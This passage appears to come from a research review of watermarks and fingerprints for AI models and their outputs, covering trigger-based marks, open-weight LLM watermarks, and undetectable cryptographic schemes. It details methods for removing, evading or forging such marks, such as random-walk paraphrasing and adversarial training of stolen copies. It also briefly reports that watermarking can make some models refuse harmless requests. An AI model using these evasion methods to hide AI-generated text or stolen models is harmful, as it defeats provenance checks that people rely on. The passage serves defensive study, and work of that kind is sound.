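Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew part of how the triggers were made. The first knew that each trigger combined four pictures, but not which classes the pictures came from. After this attacker used that knowledge in fine-tuning, the stolen copy's trigger score levelled off above 40%. An attacker who also knew the four classes cut the score to 27.1%, which is narrowly above the pass mark and well above the unmarked models' scores. This attacker didn't combine the knowledge with pruning or a change of network. When the team tried to work out the classes from a stolen model, it identified at most two of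 the four.

A thief could also try to detect the test. A standard detector of unusual inputs flagged 17.1% of the CIFAR-10 triggers and 0.3% of ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues count this as a success for the watermark because most triggers go undetected, but if a judge sent all 2,000 triggers, the detector would flag about 340 of them, compared with about six of 2,000 ordinary pictures. A service that looks at the whole batch, as Bob does in Głuch and colleagues' theorem, could easily notice the difference and refuse to answer.

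### A mark set off by compression

In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hide the trigger in image compression. The owner converts pictures into patterns of coarse and fine detail, rounds away some of the fine detail as JPEG does, and trains the model to assign every picture treated this way to one class. The owner also trains it on cropped, rotated, blurred and otherwise altered versions so that the triggers still work after preprocessing.

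On CIFAR-10, 98.1% of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning, and more than 95% worked after pruning 90% of the weights. But the fine-tuning changed only the last layer, which is a mild test for a mark that affects the whole network. The attacks were standard methods, and none exploited the fact that compression triggers the mark. An attacker who knew this could make unlimited triggers by compressing pictures. The only remaining secret would be the target class, which the model's outputs on those pictures would immediately show.

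The extraction results also need to be checked against the copies' accuracy, because a broken model that always answered with the target class would score 100% on the triggers. A copy made with CIFAR-100 pictures classified 72.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, against 88.1% for the original, and 98.9% of the triggers worked on it. But copies of a traffic-sign classifier reached 100% on the triggers with less than 5% accuracy on ordinary signs.

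ComMark also conflicts with adversarial robustness. Yang and colleagues' similarity scores for CIFAR-10 correspond to a typical change of about 1.8 out of 255 per pixel value, or an L2 distance of about 0.4. Almost any picture therefore has a mislabelled neighbour at that distance. If a classifier had a certified radius of 0.5 around a picture, the watermark could not work on that picture. Honest customers may also activate the trigger by accident, since many people store their pictures as JPEG files.

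### Language models with public weights

The best-known watermarks for generated text change the program that picks each next word, without changing the model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with a different program that doesn't add the watermark. For the watermark to survive this, it must be in the weights, as a model watermark, and still appear in the text, as an output watermark.

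Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put it in the last layer. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and chooses a token with probability proportional to e^score. Part of the score can be a bias, a constant that belongs to the token whatever the preceding text. The scheme works like this:

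1. For every token t, the owner draws a secret number Δ_t from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ε and adds it to the token's bias.
2. To test a model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the matching Δ_t, and adds up the products. A large sum reveals the mark.
3. To test a text, the owner adds up Δ_t over the distinct tokens in it. Unmarked text should give a sum close to zero, while marked text uses the favoured tokens more often and gives a positive one.

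With ε = 0.5, raising a token's bias by one standard deviation makes that token about 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. The mark shifts every answer slightly instead of making a few answers wrong. It doesn't depend on a trigger in the input, so the distance argument doesn't apply.

No watermark can survive an attacker who can train an equally good model without it. Christ and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker doesn't know the original biases. After seeing the marked model, the attacker believes each original bias is normally distributed around its marked value, with standard deviation ε, and so can't tell whether the owner raised or lowered it.

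The trade-off follows from geometry. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the owner's secret change to the biases has a length of about ε√n. An attacker who moves the biases a distance D in a direction chosen without knowing the secret typically moves them only about D/√n along the secret direction. Undoing the owner's change therefore requires a D of about εn, which is √n times the length of that change. The theorem proves a slightly weaker bound, on the order of εn/√(log n). With 50,000 tokens, that is nearly 60 times the owner's change, ignoring constant factors. The theorem defines quality by distance from the original biases, so an attacker who moves them that far has by definition ruined the model.

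The proof for generated text covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases. It assumes that the text has enough distinct tokens and that the model often has several plausible ways to continue. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes to the model wouldn't help an attacker more than changing these biases.

The tests used two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The detector found at least 80% of the smaller model's marked responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. The attack on the larger model added fresh random noise to its biases. Noise of the same size as the mark left detection above 80% when ε was at least 0.6. At ε = 1, noise twice the size of the mark reduced the quality score given by another language model to zero, compared with about 60 out of 100 for unmarked text. The detector still recognised at least half of these responses.

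The proved trade-off is steeper than the one in these results, because short texts contain little evidence of the watermark. At ε = 0.3, the bound on missed detections is useful only for texts with more than about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

### Changes that honest users make

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way around this proof. Prominent open models have no biases in their last layer, so the owner has to add some, and a user can remove them. The theorem still holds, but it assumes the attacker is uncertain about the original biases, and in these models they were all zero.

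They therefore included a related method, GaussMark, which adds secret Gaussian noise to the model's existing weights. To test a text, the owner computes how each marked weight would have to change to make the text more probable, then checks whether these changes line up with the noise. This can work with any architecture, but each test requires running the model forwards and part of the way backwards. Another approach, distillation, trains the model to imitate text with an ordinary output watermark until it produces the watermark without a special sampling program. According to Christ and colleagues, earlier work found that fine-tuning destroys a distilled watermark.

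Gloaguen and colleagues are mainly interested in users who have no wish to remove anything. People routinely adapt open models and share the results, and a watermark that disappears on the way can't identify the text that the adapted models write. The team calls a mark durable if it survives four common changes:

- **Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. The tests used eight and four bits.
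- **Pruning** sets individual weights to zero, chosen so that the model's internal signals change as little as possible.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several models. The tests merged the marked model with its unmarked original, which is harsher than usual, because outsiders normally have only marked versions to merge.
- **Fine-tuning** teaches the model a subject or trains it to follow instructions, by changing either all the weights or a small set of added ones.

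Merging can weaken even a mark spread over many weights. An equal mix of two models with similar weights is almost their average, so it keeps only about half of the secret noise. The comparison covered distilled marks and the two kinds of Gaussian noise. Most of these marks survived some of the changes, but none survived all four.

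## Can a watermark in generated text or images withstand a determined attacker?

A company that runs its language model as a service can put the watermark in the program that picks each token, by making some of the random choices depend on a secret key. Its customers can't replace that program, as users of open weights can, so they can only try to remove the watermark from the text or picture they receive.

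### How a secret key biases random choices

The best-known method uses green lists. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one of several that Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, later attacked, the program uses the key and the last few tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a green list, with a new list at every step. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The detector has the key, so it can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a suspect text. If each list covers half the vocabulary, a text of n tokens with G green ones gets the score

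z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2. Unmarked text scores that high less than once in 50,000 times.

Green lists change the model's probabilities. Another method keeps the probabilities and replaces the random numbers. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, explain it for a simplified model that writes bits instead of words. At each step the model gives a probability p that the next bit is 1, and the program reads a bit x from a random-looking string, the seed. One rule that works is to write a 1 with probability

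p + min(p, 1 − p), if x = 1

p − min(p, 1 − p), if x = 0

Half of the seed's bits are 1, so the overall probability is still p. With p = 0.3, the program writes a 1 in 60% of cases when x is 1 and never when x is 0, so the text agrees with the seed 80% of the time. A detector that knows the seed can measure this agreement. With p = 0.05, the text agrees with the seed only 55% of the time, because the next bit is almost always 0. Any output watermark therefore needs text in which more than one continuation was reasonably likely.

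The distance argument doesn't apply to watermarks in generated text or images, so they needn't conflict with the model's own adversarial robustness. But the detector is itself a classifier, which sorts texts or images into marked and unmarked. An attacker who rewords a marked text until the detector misses the mark has made an adversarial example for the detector, and so has one who gets it to accept an unmarked text as marked. A robust output watermark therefore needs an adversarially robust detector, so the two aims don't compete here.

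A robustness certificate for a photograph covers changes only up to a stated size, but a student who wants to remove the watermark from a generated essay can change every sentence, as long as the essay stays good.

### Why a long enough random walk erases any mark

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality. A weak watermark only has to withstand a stated set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools:

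- A **quality judge** gives any response y to a prompt x a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1.
- A **perturbation step** turns y into a randomly altered version, for instance by rewriting a few words. With probability at least ε_pert, the new version is as good as the old one.

The attacker starts from the marked response and applies the perturbation step repeatedly, keeping a new version only if the judge scores it at least as high as the original. This produces a random walk among good responses. The theorem requires that the walk can get from any good response to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. Under these conditions, the starting point gradually stops affecting where the walk is. After enough steps, the probability of being at each response depends only on the judge and the perturbation step, neither of which depends on the key.

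The watermark's false-positive rate, ε_pos, is the highest probability that the detector flags a text written without the key, where the probability is taken over the random choice of key. The walk ends at a text that is in effect written without the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most about ε_pos.

In the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate. A 10% false-positive rate gives a 45% success rate. The attack needs on the order of t/ε_pert perturbations, where t is the mixing time, the number of accepted steps until the response barely depends on the starting one. The success probability is halved because the theorem assumes the walk moves freely only among responses of at least median quality. If it also moves freely among weaker responses, the success rate approaches 1 − ε_pos. The attacker doesn't need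 to know the key or which scheme the service uses.

Suppose a text has 20 places where either of two words would be equally acceptable, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, good versions. The key determines which word in each pair is green, and the service returns the version with all 20 green words. The detector flags the 2.1% of versions that have at least 15 green words. The attacker, who doesn't know which words are green, repeatedly picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose between its two words.

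After 20 steps, about seven places are still untouched and the text has 13.6 green words on average. Reaching every place at least once takes 72 steps on average. A coin toss has then decided every word, so all the versions are equally likely and the detector flags the text 2.1% of the time, whatever the key. If half of the attacker's proposals were unacceptable words, the judge would reject them and the attack would take about twice as long.

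This example favors the attacker because each word can change without affecting the others. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) consider a request for a story that either *Star Wars* or *The Lord of the Rings* would satisfy. Turning one into the other through small changes would produce muddled mixtures along the way, which a strict judge would reject. Good responses may therefore form separate groups, and the walk could not leave the group it starts in.

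Zhang and colleagues argue that their assumption should hold wherever watermarking is possible, because a watermark also needs a large set of good responses. But a watermark doesn't need those responses to be connected by small changes. For example, a service could use the key to choose a story's plot, and a walk that stays within that plot would not erase the choice. A single story contains few such choices, though, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

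Zhang and colleagues also expect more capable models to favour the attacker, and they offer a thought experiment. If a prompt has N good answers, the attacker could add an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one of them meets. A model that follows the prompt then has no choice of answers left for embedding a watermark. In the 20-word example, the model might have to search a million versions to find one that meets the condition, and a long text has vastly more versions.

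The experiments used the random walk. The 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 wrote 200-token continuations of news articles, each with one of three watermarks. A much weaker model then rewrote short spans, and a model trained on human preferences was the main judge. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags detection scores above 1.645. The attack lowered the average score from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of green lists, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a scheme that replaces the random numbers.

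For texts on which the attack succeeded, GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, preferred the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. It also judged 40 texts that the weak model had written alone and rated them all much worse than the marked text, so the attacker was relying on the stronger model's work. A similar attack on images, which repainted small squares, raised the average p-values for two watermarks from below 0.0001 to 0.059 and 0.206. The first is only just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary.

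### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both tools on longer texts and had people check the results. They generated 270 watermarked texts for education, journalism and creative writing with Llama 3.1 70B. A third of the texts used green lists that depended on the preceding tokens. Another third used SIR, which chooses green lists by the meaning of the preceding text, so that rewording should affect them less. The rest used Adaptive, which marks only the places where the model had many options. The attacks ranged from replacing single words, for up to 1,000 steps, to rewriting the whole document up to 100 times.

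The first question was whether the walk forgets its start. A standard bound on the mixing time is of the order

(1 / (1 − g)) × ln(1 / (π_min × ε))

where g is a number below 1 that measures how slowly the walk forgets, π_min is the smallest long-run probability of any response, and ε is the error allowed. In the 20-word example, g is 0.95, and the bound comes to about 370 steps for an error of 1%. For real text, nobody can compute g, because the calculation involves every possible response.

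Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore used an indirect test. They gave a language model two responses to the same prompt, along with an altered version of one of them, and asked which response had been altered. If the walk's edits had removed every trace of the original response, the model would have been right about half the time. Llama 3.1 was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

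A few hundred steps are therefore too few for the theorem's guarantee, but a text with a recognisable origin may no longer carry the watermark. Suppose a text has 200 two-word places and 130 green words, and the attacker redraws a random place 200 times. On average, the text then has 111 green words, which lowers z from 4.2 to 1.6. Its origin is still obvious, because it agrees with the original at about 137 places, compared with 100 for an unrelated version. Zhang and colleagues' walks hadn't fully mixed either, since their green-list mark still scored 1.6, and a completely erased one would score about 0.

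The quality judges were a more serious obstacle. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared their judgements with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that penalises both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected changes. Llama 3.1 judging its own texts, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested, reached 66.9%. In a long attack these mistakes add up, and the text gets worse without the attacker's software detecting it.

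Averaged over all combinations of watermark and attack, the attacks removed the mark in 26.1% of cases. The estimated success rate fell to 10.5% after people compared a sample of these texts with the originals. Both averages include attacks that almost never worked, such as replacing single words in texts marked with Adaptive. A determined attacker would choose a better method, so the success rate of the best attack on each watermark is more informative.

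| Watermark | Best attack after human review | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | Rewriting six-token spans | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| SIR | Rewriting sentences | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| Adaptive | Rewriting the whole document | 45.2% | 18.1% |

Each figure in the last column comes from reviews of at most 20 texts, and the ten reviewers were volunteers with no special training in language. An attacker who reads the results can also discard the bad ones and try again. With access to the detector, the attacker can stop as soon as it no longer finds the watermark, and in these tests 36.4% of the walks fell below the detection threshold at some point.

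*Sandcastles in the Storm* is good evidence that easy, fully automatic watermark removal doesn't work. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is conditional on its assumptions. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack work, and the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Both papers exclude attackers who have an unmarked model as good as the marked one, since that model's output has no watermark to remove.

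### Marks that nobody can notice without the key

Cryptography can guarantee that a watermark doesn't measurably lower quality. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) call a watermark undetectable if the marked model is computationally indistinguishable from the original to anyone without the key, even after many queries with prompts of their choice. Such a watermark can't cause any loss of quality that an efficient test could measure, because that test would then distinguish the two models. They also require a negligible false-positive rate, because a false accusation of using AI can do serious harm.

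An undetectable watermark only works on text with enough randomness. Christ, Gunn and Zamir measure this randomness by the empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives exactly that response. They prove that if a scheme reliably marks responses with t bits, someone without the key can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. The 20-word example has 20 bits, so 2^t is only about a million. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, put realistic text at about one bit per word, so short answers can't carry an undetectable mark.

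In the 2023 construction, the model first writes normally until its response contains enough entropy. The program then combines this opening with the key to produce random-looking numbers, which determine the word choices that follow. Because the opening differs between responses, so do the numbers. The detector searches for a stretch of text that matches numbers produced this way. The watermark survives cropping if a long enough stretch remains, but scattered changes of wording can remove it.

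Christ, Gunn and Zamir also prove that no undetectable watermark is completely safe from removal. If users can specify how a response begins, they can request it one token at a time, with a new query for each token. A single token has too little entropy to carry an undetectable mark, so the assembled response has almost exactly the original model's distribution. The attack needs neither a quality judge nor a second model, but at GPT-4's 2023 prices it would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960.

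### Codes that tolerate editing

The seed needs some redundancy to survive scattered changes. Reusing one fixed seed would give the detector something to compare with, but it would also bias every response towards the same words in the same places, which users could notice. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, reduce this problem by generating seeds from a random machine with a limited number of states, which allows exponentially many different responses.

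Christ and Gunn solved this problem in 2024 with pseudorandom codes, error-correcting codes whose strings look random to anyone without the key. The service draws a fresh code string as the seed for each response, and the detector treats the text as a damaged copy of that string.

Their main construction hides parity checks in the strings. The key is a list of small sets of positions, and before the service adds some random noise, the bits in each set always have an even sum. In an unrelated string, about half of the checks hold. If a share p of the bits is wrong, a check on t positions holds with probability

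½ + ½ × (1 − 2p)^t

When 20% of the bits are wrong, a check on three positions holds 60.8% of the time, so the detector needs only a few hundred checks. A check on ten positions holds 50.3% of the time, so the detector needs hundreds of thousands. But smaller sets of positions are easier to guess. A string of 10,000 bits has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ sets of three positions, which an attacker could try one by one, and about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. Christ and Gunn therefore let the set size grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

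*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* uses such a code to choose the starting noise of a diffusion model. In the most robust version, each check covers three positions, and Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that an attacker could find the key by trying every set of three positions.

Christ and Gunn prove that their text watermark tolerates any fixed rate of random substitutions below one half, provided the text is long enough and has enough entropy. If the text is also varied enough, the watermark tolerates any rate of random deletions below 100%. The model's certainty reduces this tolerance because it makes the text disagree with the seed before anyone edits it. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, they disagree at 45% of the positions.

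The guarantee is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the random walk makes more changes than the guarantee covers, and the theorem allows any number of changes that preserve quality. In the 20-word example, the finished walk has changed half the words on average, so the text no longer contains any information about the original choices. A code can tolerate changes to 40% or even 49% of the words if the text is long enough, but not 50%. Pseudorandom codes therefore give weak watermarks in Zhang and colleagues' sense. Such watermarks can still help to trace copied text, keep generated text out of training data or meet a legal duty to mark it.

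### Edits chosen by an attacker

Random substitutions are a poor model of someone trying to remove a watermark. Insertions and deletions are also hard to handle because a single missing bit shifts all the later ones, so the parity checks are applied to the wrong positions. Golowich and Moitra (2024) built a watermark that withstands a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an attacker, but their code uses an alphabet that grows with the required security, so each word of the text would need an unrealistic amount of entropy.

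Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed that obstacle in December 2025. They disguise the strings of a Reed-Solomon code, a classical error-correcting code, with a secret shuffle of the positions, further secret shuffles that change the symbols at each position, and random noise that alters some of the result. The detector undoes the shuffles and corrects the errors. The watermark is undetectable and tolerates a constant share of attacker-chosen edits in text with realistic entropy.

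The watermark survives any pattern of errors up to the limit its underlying code can correct, even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. Knowing where the mark is therefore doesn't help the attacker remove it within that limit. This guarantee is the counterpart of a certified radius for a classifier. It would allow a company to publish the detector without making removal easier, although the key would also reveal which texts carry the mark. Preventing people with the key from forging the mark requires an additional method.

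The tolerated share may be small. For text with α bits of entropy per token, it is on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the entropy cuts it by a factor of about 128. The proof of undetectability also relies on a new conjecture that the disguised strings look random. Christ, Golowich and colleagues show that this conjecture follows from an earlier one about shuffled data, and that no two of the three disguises are enough in general. Earlier codes all had small hidden patterns that an attacker could eventually find by trial and error, but the new code has no known weakness of this kind.

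*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the assumptions behind Christ and Gunn's code instead of the new conjecture. Its codes are public-key, so anyone can embed the mark but only the holder of the secret key can detect it. The construction converts edits into substitutions by copying each bit of the text a random number of times. Then k edits may cause on the order of k² substitutions, so the method works only if edits are rare.

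For binary strings, the tolerated number of edits grows more slowly than the length. If it grows as the square root of the length, for example, a string of 10,000 bits tolerates about 100 edits, or 1%, and a string of a million bits tolerates 1,000, or 0.1%. In return, nearly half of the string's bits can carry a message, such as a customer number. Compared with the 2025 code, the 2026 code withstands less editing but has better-tested foundations and carries more information.

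### Training an image detector to resist attack

Many image watermarks use two neural networks trained together. An encoder hides a message in a picture by changing the pixels slightly, and a decoder reads it back. Developers often train both networks on distorted pictures so that the decoder can still recover the message from a damaged one. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* counts this as adversarial training, although the distortions are random rather than chosen to do the most harm.

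The paper, from May 2026, found that such training can expose the user's identity, meaning the secret message they embed in all their pictures. An attacker who estimates the difference between a marked picture and its original can add that difference to another picture, so that the user seems to have marked that one too. The attacker can also work out the message by comparing the difference with marks obtained from the embedding service.

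The tests used 100-bit messages, two watermarks called StegaStamp and HiDDeN, and pictures from COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (faces). The table shows the percentage of correct bits when the attacker had one marked picture. Guessing would give 50%.

| | StegaStamp, COCO | StegaStamp, CelebA | HiDDeN, COCO | HiDDeN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged picture, ordinary training | 67.9 | 83.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 |
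| Forged picture, training with distortions | 95.4 | 100 | 62.9 | 68.9 |
| Recovered message, ordinary training | 83 | 76 | 63 | 67 |
| Recovered message, training with distortions | 97 | 98 | 66 | 69 |

The extra training turned a partial leak into an almost complete one for StegaStamp, but had a much smaller effect on HiDDeN. When the attacker had 30 pictures instead of one, the training made hardly any difference to forged HiDDeN pictures, which stayed below 59%.

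According to the paper, the leak occurs because the encoder puts more of the message into the pixels and the decoder gets better at reading it from unfamiliar pictures. A third version of the watermark uses randomized smoothing to certify that small changes won't erase the mark, and this can make the mark much stronger. With the largest amount of Gaussian noise, the reported image quality for StegaStamp on COCO corresponds to a typical change of about 26 out of 255 per pixel value, up from about 7 with ordinary training.

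Training a detector against watermark removal teaches it to recognize marked pictures after they have been changed, but not to reject a genuine mark on the wrong picture. An adversarially robust detector has to avoid both errors, and here reducing one increased the other.

The paper's remedy penalises the encoder when the difference between the marked and original pictures reveals the message. For StegaStamp trained with distortions, this cut the share of bits recovered from 97% to 83% on COCO and from 98% to 78% on CelebA. But forgery remained easy. With 30 pictures, the attacker still got about 95% of the bits right on both datasets.

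A detector that anyone can query also gives attackers information about how to remove the mark. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who use a decoder's responses to train a separate network that removes watermarks. Its defence slightly alters the decoder's output or internal signals, so that the attacker's network trains on misleading gradients. This stopped the attack in every test, both on generated pictures and on photographs from which a model had removed rain. But the defence only hides useful information from attackers, so pictures that fool the decoder still exist. It gives no protection against Zhang and colleagues' random walk, which doesn't use the decoder's gradients.

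### Does the watermark change how a language model behaves?

A green list could affect refusals because the first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. Suppose a model starts with a word of refusal 10% of the time and otherwise with a word of agreement, and the watermark adds 2 to the scores of green tokens. The probability of refusal rises to about 45% if only the refusing word is green, and falls to about 1.5% if only the agreeing word is green.

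Verma (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found that, with two watermarking schemes, some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too many harmless requests. These shifts remained after Verma accounted for the general loss of text quality. His remedy is to generate several watermarked replies and have a separate model choose the best one. Two to four replies were enough to largely restore truthfulness, safety and helpfulness, and the watermark remained just as easy to detect. However, the service has to generate two to four times as much text.

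An undetectable watermark avoids the problem without this extra work. If it changed how often the model refused some set of prompts, a user could tell the marked model from the original by counting refusals, which the definition of undetectability rules out. The same holds for adversarial prompts, written to get round a model's safety training, because the definition lets the tester choose any prompts and adapt them to earlier replies. As long as an efficient test can recognise a harmful reply, the marked model must be as resistant to these prompts as the original, up to a negligible difference, and it keeps all of the original's weaknesses.

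## Can a copied model be recognised without planting anything in it?

Fingerprints avoid the loss of adversarial robustness that Szyller and Asokan measured, because the owner doesn't train any wrong answers into the model. But a fingerprint has to be a trait that copies inherit and independent models lack. Early fingerprints for image classifiers used adversarial examples, and an adversarially robust model should have few of them.

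### Points near the decision boundary

Two classifiers trained separately can agree on almost every photograph and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, use points near these boundaries as a fingerprint. The owner starts from a picture that the model assigns to class i, picks another class j, and changes the picture to minimise

ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max over other classes t of Z_t − Z_i)

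where each Z is the model's score for a class, and ReLU(s) is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum reaches zero once class j leads class i by at least k and no third class scores higher than i. The owner collects 100 such points with the labels the model gives them. A suspect model that returns the same labels on enough of them counts as a copy.

The choice of k matters because slight fine-tuning can change the label of a point on the boundary, while independent classifiers tend to give the same label to a point far beyond it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the test distinguished modified copies from independent models. An adversarially robust model can have this kind of fingerprint too, because every classifier has boundaries and the points don't have to be close to a photograph.

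Cao and colleagues made all their copies from the stolen weights, by fine-tuning, partial retraining or pruning. Their fingerprint doesn't survive model extraction, in which a copy is trained from scratch on the model's answers. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) found that such copies gave the expected label on 17.6% of the fingerprint's points, compared with 16.3% for independent models.

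### Examples that fool only copies

Lukas and colleagues therefore searched for adversarial examples that an extracted copy inherits. A copy learns the original's labels, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns the true labels, so their weaknesses should differ somewhat. An example is conferrable if it produces the same wrong label in copies but not in independent models. Its score is

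(share of copies fooled) × (1 − share of independent models fooled)

The owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent models, searches for small changes to pictures that raise the score, and keeps the changed pictures that score at least 0.95. These pictures were much less effective at separating copies from independent models when tested on models not used in the search. The table shows how often models gave the expected label on CIFAR-10, and the threshold for calling a model a copy.

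| Largest change allowed | Copies | Independent models | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 63% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 87% |

Examples with larger changes transfer to more copies, but also to more independent models. An owner may accuse an innocent developer if the examples transfer very well, or miss a copy if they transfer less. In a small trial on unseen models, the test made no mistakes with changes of up to 0.025 and a pass mark of 75%.

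Independent models match so often because the expected labels aren't random. Many of the examples cause a cat to be labelled as a dog or a car as a truck, and other models make the same mistakes. The binomial calculation for random labels therefore doesn't apply, and the pass mark is only as reliable as the sample of independent models used to set it.

If a dishonest owner left the second factor out of the score, the search would find examples that fool as many models as possible. This is in effect the false claim that Liu and colleagues demonstrated. In the extreme case of Głuch and colleagues' transferable attack, every model within the budget would fail, and the test couldn't tell which models were copies.

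### Adversarial training of the copy

A thief can evade this test by adversarially training the copy. The fingerprint consists of the wrong labels the model gives to slightly altered pictures, and adversarial training is designed to correct such errors. Copies trained this way gave the expected label on only 15% of the examples with changes of up to 0.025, while independent models gave it on more than 50%.

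The evasion also didn't reduce accuracy. The copies classified 89.75% of test pictures correctly, compared with 89.30% for the original. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by several points, so this version was probably mild, but it was still enough to evade recognition. Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarial training in the search for examples, but they didn't test this. A judge can't treat adversarial training as a sign of guilt, because it also protects honest developers from false claims.

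The robustness of the owner's model is a further problem. A change of 0.025 is about 6/255, so if it is measured in L-infinity, as seems likely, a picture on which the model is stable to 8/255 can't supply an example. Today's robust models still leave some candidate pictures, about 1,800 in the test set for the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison. Lukas and colleagues fingerprinted only an ordinarily trained model, so their results don't show whether examples made from these pictures would identify copies. Fewer candidates would remain as models became more robust.

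### Recognising the training data

Dataset inference, the test for models trained on the owner's data, relies on a classifier's tendency to be more stable around its training pictures. The version that only queries the suspect model has three steps:

1. The owner moves a picture in a random direction until its label changes, and repeats this in other directions to estimate how far the picture is from the decision boundary.
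2. Using their own model, the owner trains a small network to distinguish the distances for private training pictures from those for public pictures.
3. The owner measures the same distances on the suspect model and tests whether the private pictures stand out there too.

Ten private pictures can be enough for a verdict, though measuring 100 takes up to 30,000 queries.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the test also flags models that were not copied. They split the CIFAR-10 training pictures randomly into two halves and trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten private pictures, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's model and 10⁻⁸ for the independent one. On CIFAR-100, the independent model's p-value was about 0.01, still low enough to flag it wrongly at the usual threshold. Revealing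 more private pictures lowered the independent model's p-value further.

The original evaluation didn't reveal this because its independent model had been trained on the same public pictures that the test used for comparison, so the private ones didn't stand out.

Szyller and colleagues attribute the false positives to models having similar decision boundaries when their training data comes from the same distribution. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the independent model had seen neither the owner's half nor the public test pictures and should have treated them alike. CIFAR-10's training and test pictures may differ in some unnoticed way. If so, the test partly detects familiarity with a kind of picture instead of with the owner's particular pictures. It could then wrongly flag a company that bought similar data from the same vendor, a case Szyller and colleagues also worry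 about. Neither a larger network nor more data in the second step removed the false positives.

A thief who adversarially trains a model on the stolen data can also escape the test, at a cost of 6 to 13 points of accuracy. (In Szyller and Asokan's earlier experiments, where the test still worked, it was the owner who used adversarial training.)

### Reading a language model's weights

The owner of a language model can compare its weights directly with a suspect model's if they can read both, but a thief can disguise the stolen weights without changing the model's answers. The order of a layer's internal signals is arbitrary, so the thief can shuffle them in one weight matrix and undo the shuffle in the next. *FNF* (2026) reports that shuffling and rescaling defeat direct comparison, but that its own fingerprint still recognised the disguised models.

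*SELF* (2025) fingerprints a model using singular values and eigenvalues computed from its weights. These values describe how matrices stretch their inputs, and they can be chosen so that the order of the signals doesn't affect them. In its test on OPT-1.3B, disguising the model changed the weights substantially but hardly affected the outputs or the fingerprint.

Besides shuffling, a thief who knows the method can train the model to evade it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how internal signals develop as two models process the same secret texts. In its strongest test, the thief chose other texts and fine-tuned the model to process them differently from the original while still doing its task. Raising the weight on evasion from 5 to 10 barely reduced the similarity on the owner's 200 secret texts, but it substantially damaged the performance of Falcon3-7B,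 one of the models tested. The thief trained for only 1,000 steps, so a longer attack might evade detection better.

These fingerprints don't depend on wrong answers, so they don't conflict with adversarial robustness. They are useful when someone republishes a model's weights under another name. They don't help if the thief only offers a prediction service, and they are unlikely to identify a model trained on the original's answers, because that model has its own weights.

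### Questions that identify a model

Other fingerprints use only a model's answers. LLMmap, described in *Say Shibboleth* (2026), sends an application eight questions and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version from the replies. Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that such classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of models. General similarity between answers is weaker evidence, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls tests based on it unreliable. It looks instead for sequences that a model memorised in training.

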